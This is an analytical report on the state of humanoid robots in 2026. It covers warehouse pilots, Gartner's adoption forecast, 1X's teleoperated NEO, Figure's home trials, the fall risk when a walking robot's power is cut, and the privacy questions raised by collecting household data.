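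In January 2026, Hyundai aimed to start using Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot for car assembly in 2028. Hyundai owns both the robot maker and the car plant, which should make Atlas easier to introduce because Boston Dynamics doesn't have to persuade an outside customer or negotiate a contract. For the same reason, its use there will be weaker evidence than a purchase by an outside company.

The American company Apptronik has been working with a customer, GXO, since 2024, and its Apollo robot completed a US pilot this year, according to Nexithon Technologies. The companies have also tried Apollo on more than 50 logistics tasks at Apptronik's test site. That range is interesting because most humanoids at work do a single task, but without success rates it isn't possible to tell how many of them Apollo did well.

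On 12 November, GXO and Apptronik announced a plan for up to 1,000 Apollo robots in GXO's warehouses over four years. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), trials in working warehouses will begin in 2027 and cover picking, packing, sorting and moving cases and totes. GXO will judge each use against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. If the robots meet them, the first deployment will follow in North America in late 2027.

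The agreement is a letter of intent for up to 1,000 robots, so GXO could end up taking none. GXO is also expanding its trials with Agility and a third maker, Reflex Robotics. Koetsier takes the agreement as a clear signal of GXO's confidence, and it may be, but a company sure that one robot was ready would be less likely to keep testing three. GXO probably expects humanoids to work eventually and doesn't know whose will work first.

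### Gartner's forecast and the makers' reply

The research firm Gartner predicted in January 2026 that by 2028 fewer than 100 companies would get humanoids past the experimental stage in manufacturing and supply chains, and fewer than 20 would use them in production. It expected most of those to keep the robots in tightly controlled settings. Its analyst Abdil Tunca called the technology "immature and far from meeting expectations for versatility and cost-effectiveness" (quoted by Sellers). These two shortcomings are close to Wang's two reasons, although Wang sells humanoids and Gartner advises companies on whether to buy them.

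Gartner's forecast counts companies, so a large rise in the number of robots would not by itself disprove it. Agility's order for 1,000 robots, for example, comes from a single customer. The forecast is also about adoption, and a robot could match a worker well before 20 cautious companies had changed their operations to use it. But Gartner also expects wheeled, purpose-built robots to outperform humanoids in busy warehouses for now, which is a judgement about ability.

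Makers reply that robots become reliable through pilots. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* calls work at real sites "crucial for validating and hardening" the robot's basic skills, such as keeping its balance under different loads and recognising objects in different light. Sellers also quotes Arnaud Robert, the president of Hexagon Robotics, who said the industry was now focused on how quickly humanoids could become "productive, versatile, and scalable".

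The makers are right that a laboratory can't replace this experience. Some faults turn up only once in 10,000 attempts, and engineers have to see a fault before they can fix it. Progress is slow for the same reason. At Flowery Branch's average of about 270 totes a day, a fault that rare would appear once every seven or eight working weeks. More robots at more sites would expose such faults sooner, and GXO's next Digits and the Apollo trials both start in 2027.

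## Checking robots in homes, shops and public places

The general-tasks reading of Huang's forecast requires a robot that copes with places it has never seen, so homes are the obvious place to test it. Warehouse operators can train staff to keep clear of a robot and give it identical bins all day, whereas people at home are untrained and their belongings vary. Someone may move a chair, the light may fade, or a toddler may sit down where the robot was about to step, and no engineer is nearby to free a stuck arm.

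Mistakes also have worse consequences at home. A robot that handled 30 dishes a day with the 98% accuracy that Agility reports for bins would make about three mistakes every five days. If a third of its mistakes broke a dish, the household would lose one about every five days.

Homes are more forgiving than factories in one respect, because speed matters less. A slow robot holds up a conveyor, but few people mind if it takes all afternoon to do the laundry while they are out.

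### NEO's orders and deliveries

The best-known home humanoid is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) introduced it on 28 October 2025 as the first "consumer-ready" humanoid. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months. It is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and runs for about four hours on a charge.

Customers ordered 10,000 NEOs in five days, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026). An order required only a $200 deposit, which DroneXL (2025) describes as refundable. The deposits total about $2 million, compared with $200 million if every customer buys the robot outright. They show that many people want a robot housekeeper, but do not yet show that those people want NEO.

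In April 2026, 1X told these customers that some would get their robot in 2026 and others later. Its new factory in Hayward, California, can build up to 10,000 robots a year, but 1X was giving priority to its own staff, who were testing NEOs at home. By then the factory had made 17,000 motors. Each NEO has 44 motors for its hands, one for each of the 22 independent movements in each hand. If the 17,000 included hand motors, they were enough for fewer than 390 robots.

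According to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, 1X was due to begin delivering Neo to private customers by the end of 2026. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still expected the first deliveries at the end of the year. Even if 1X meets that schedule, customers will have had Neo for too short a time by Huang's deadline to show that it runs a household reliably.

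### What NEO does alone

A human operator with a virtual-reality headset controlled NEO when Joanna Stern tested it for The Wall Street Journal, although the launch announcement says that the robot "automates everyday chores". Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes her main findings, including that NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher.

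If a person folds a shirt in 15 seconds, NEO's speed ratio was about 0.13, even with a person controlling it. Better AI alone would therefore not have made it as fast as a person. Some of the delay probably came from the headset, since folding cloth by remote control is awkward. The near fall is more worrying because the robot would have to close a dishwasher door every day.

That test is more than a year old, and the hardware has improved since. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes new water-resistant hands that sense touch and control their force, but adds that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. According to Scholastic, NEO can already step around objects that move into its path and stay upright when someone bumps it. In February, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) listed unloading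 the dishwasher and watering plants as typical jobs, and reported that NEO still needed help.

1X provides that help through its "Expert" mode, in which an employee takes over the robot remotely after the owner authorises a session. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that the operators wear Quest 3 headsets and that 1X also uses their work to train NEO's neural network.

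1X seems unlikely to offer remote operators permanently at the current price. If an operator costs $20 an hour, the whole $499 monthly subscription pays for about 25 hours, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot. 1X therefore has a strong incentive to make NEO more autonomous or to ration the help. In judging the forecast, however, every minute with an operator counts as an intervention, because a person is doing the housework, slowly, through the robot.

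### Figure's thirty rented homes

Figure has better evidence of autonomy in homes but isn't selling to households yet. Its founder and chief executive, Brett Adcock, says the company will start consumer sales only once it has proved the robot safe and reliable, and that customers will probably lease it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

In September, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 software in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that were not in its training data. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, completing 237 of 420 trials (56%). *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) notes that Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. This is a stricter measure than the one Physical Intelligence reported for its kitchen tests, which was the share of instructions followed. Figure's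 robots also had legs, unlike Physical Intelligence's.

It is the closest any humanoid came this year to the general-tasks test, and the sample is large enough to take seriously. But it covered only three kinds of chore, and a robot with those odds would complete three chores in a row only about 18% of the time. Adcock (2026) wrote that Figure had rented the homes. They were real homes with unfamiliar furniture, but the company could have kept out the people and pets that a robot would meet in a family's home.

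Adcock also posted four hours of footage. It presumably shows a selection from the 420 trials, because four hours would allow only 34 seconds for each, which is too short to make a bed. It is still far more informative than the usual clip. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., nobody outside the company has tested its robots in homes.

An argument in November shows that standards for public evidence are still low. Elon Musk said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged, and gave the example of a robot that could no longer find an apple after someone moved its table. Five days later Adcock answered with a 41-second clip of a Figure 03, which he called fully autonomous. The robot picked up an apple, then found it again after a person moved the table. The clip answers Musk's example, but a robot that can find one apple is still far from able to put away the shopping.

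Adcock hopes that a Figure robot will do several hours of chores in any home within six months, but stresses that he can't promise it. The interview was published on 16 November, which puts the target around May 2027. The head of a leading humanoid company would have no reason to set this target if he thought robots had already reached human level at housework.

### Shops, parks and offices

Humanoids are much more common in public places than in homes. In public places, they mostly greet, guide and entertain people. About a fifth of first-half shipments went to guiding and other services, but Counterpoint's figures combine entertainment with research, so the share used for entertainment is unclear.

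A photograph published by Global Times shows an AgiBot robot demonstrating a tea ceremony at Chimelong Spaceship Park in southern China. In June, a humanoid played football for visitors to a pop-up robot shop in New York (Xinhua, *U.S.-NEW YORK-POP-UP ROBOT STORE*, 2026). Both robots may bring in enough money to cover their cost. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times that the industry's growth no longer relies on demonstration orders and now comes from real commercial uses, including cultural tourism.

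That is a fair description of who pays, but it is weaker evidence of ability, because visitors come to see a robot. A person who poured tea at the same speed and with the same few gestures would not draw a crowd. A park that buys robots for their novelty may also stop buying them once every shopping centre has one.

The New York robot Futurist shows how a humanoid's current work differs from the plans for it. It costs $89,000 and comes from FF EAI Robotics, part of the electric-car company Faraday Future. On 3 December it walked down a packed Fifth Avenue without bumping into anyone, according to the AFP report *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* in Japan Today. It posed for photographs, made a heart shape with its hands, danced a decent Charleston and stood silently in front of a hot dog stand. It also tried to answer questions, but AFP wrote that it "declined to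 comment" to the agency.

The walk resembles Alan Fern's crowded-market test. It would be impressive if the robot did it on its own, but AFP doesn't say whether anyone was controlling it. The company showed an $89,000 humanoid in Brooklyn Bridge Park in October, and a person controlled that robot remotely while developers collected data (IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026)).

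FF's executive chairman, Jerry Wang, pitches Futurist as a parenting aide that helps children with homework through ChatGPT, and as a host or hotel receptionist that speaks 30 to 40 languages. A tablet costing a few hundred dollars can run the same software. Wang expects future versions to clear tables and serve customers, work that does need a body. The company has sold about a dozen of the full-size robots.

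Offices and shops may prove more useful tests. Mitsubishi Estate, a Japanese property company, has put AgiBot humanoids to work in its Tokyo headquarters, according to a December headline on HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. It is too soon to judge how well they work. Galbot's pharmacy robots are the better case, since staff would otherwise have to fetch the medicine. A pharmacy is much more orderly than a home, with labelled packets, fixed shelves and a counter between the customers and the robot.

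### Why switching off a walking robot isn't safe

The emergency stop on an industrial arm cuts power to the motors and applies brakes that lock the joints, so the arm stays where it is. A two-legged humanoid needs its motors to balance, so if someone cuts the power, it falls on whatever is next to it.

A simple calculation shows how serious that is. If a robot of height *L* topples stiffly, like a pole, gravity *g* brings its head to the ground at a speed of

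*v = √(3gL)*

If a robot as tall as NEO toppled over stiff, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second, or 25 km/h. From a lean of five degrees, the fall would take a little over a second, which is long enough for an alert adult to step away but not for a baby. A robot whose joints went limp would crumple and land more slowly. Weight doesn't change the speed, but a 60 kg robot would hit with twice the energy of a 30 kg one.

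An engineer can instead make the stop button trigger a controlled crouch and cut the power only when the robot is down. Futurist can already sit down slowly in its travel case and fold itself up. But a crouch takes time, a robot halfway up a staircase has nowhere to sit, and the method relies on the balance software, which may be the part that has failed. A wide wheeled base avoids most of the problem because it stays upright without power, though it can't climb stairs.

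In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization began drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Because its scope is industrial, even a finished version would not settle what is safe in a home, where the people nearby include children and nobody has had safety training.

Makers meanwhile try to make contact less harmful. 1X keeps NEO light, gives it a soft polymer body and moves its joints with tendons. It also has a reliability lab that tests parts until they break, and the lab had logged more than 20 million cycles by April. These measures are sensible, but NEO is still strong enough to hurt someone. Particle News lists its lifting capacity as about 70 kg, which is more than twice its own weight and enough to lift an adult.

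### Injuries and near misses

The most serious public safety complaint against a home-robot maker comes from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety. He sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him after he warned executives that its robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull". According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and will discredit the allegations, which no court has tested at trial. The complaint is about what the robots could do and is not a report that one has injured somebody.

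The year's best-documented mishaps were the crashes at the Beijing races, where organisers had put up barriers. The races are a poor guide to the risk at home, which could be higher because a living room has no barriers, or lower because a robot doing chores moves far more slowly than one in a sprint.

An injury-free record in homes would prove little so far because the robots have spent so few hours there. If 100 staff members each ran a NEO for four hours a day over 200 days without an injury, they would log 80,000 hours, but the true rate could still be as high as one injury in about 27,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 customers using their robots for four hours a day would have more than one injury a day among them. 1X's staff also know the robot's weaknesses and whom to call, so they probably have fewer accidents than ordinary buyers would.

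### Early customers as a source of data

1X argues that it can't finish its NEO robot without data from customers. NEO learned to walk in simulation, but the company has to collect examples of chores in real places, Scholastic reports. 1X also says that changes in lighting, clutter and household chaos have caused problems for earlier robot models, and a laboratory kitchen has too little of this variation. "If we don’t have your data, we can’t make the product better," chief executive Bernt Børnich said, as quoted in eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*. He added that the robot isn't for everyone.

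If 10,000 NEOs each recorded one hour of chores a day, they would produce 3.65 million hours a year, about 155 times the teleoperation data in GR00T 2's training. These recordings would include the robot's own movements and touch data from its hands, which video of people doing chores lacks. Many of the hours would repeat the same few jobs in the same kitchens, so the useful amount would be smaller, but no laboratory could match the variety of homes.

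Figure's results weaken the claim that customers are indispensable. The company is paying people to film their own chores, and Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, puts the cost of the plan at a billion dollars over a year. In the 30 homes, the version trained with Figure's human-behaviour data completed 56% of trials, and a version trained without it completed 9%. Figure got that improvement before it had put a robot in any customer's home. Filming also records private rooms, but the people who do it are paid, choose when to start the camera and aren't at risk of a robot falling on them.

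1X has tried to answer the privacy objection. According to eWeek, it encrypts customers' data, promises not to sell the data or use it to profile them, and lets them review what they share. Particle News reports that owners can also blur people in the operator's view and mark parts of the home as off limits. These controls are better than a promise alone, but blurring people doesn't hide a bank letter or a box of pills. Closing off more of the home also means 1X learns less about the rooms where its robot most needs practice.

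Consent is an even harder problem. The buyer accepts Børnich's "social contract", but visiting friends, cleaners and children have not agreed to it. Neither had the people in Brooklyn Bridge Park who met a robot whose developers were gathering data.

Another question is who should carry the risk while the robot learns. A remote operator may be able to help a robot that gets stuck, but a dropped connection could leave it holding a pan of hot water. 1X eventually wants NEO to help elderly and disabled people, though it says it is still refining those uses (eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*). These people have the most to gain from a robot that can fetch and carry, but many could not get out of its way if it fell.
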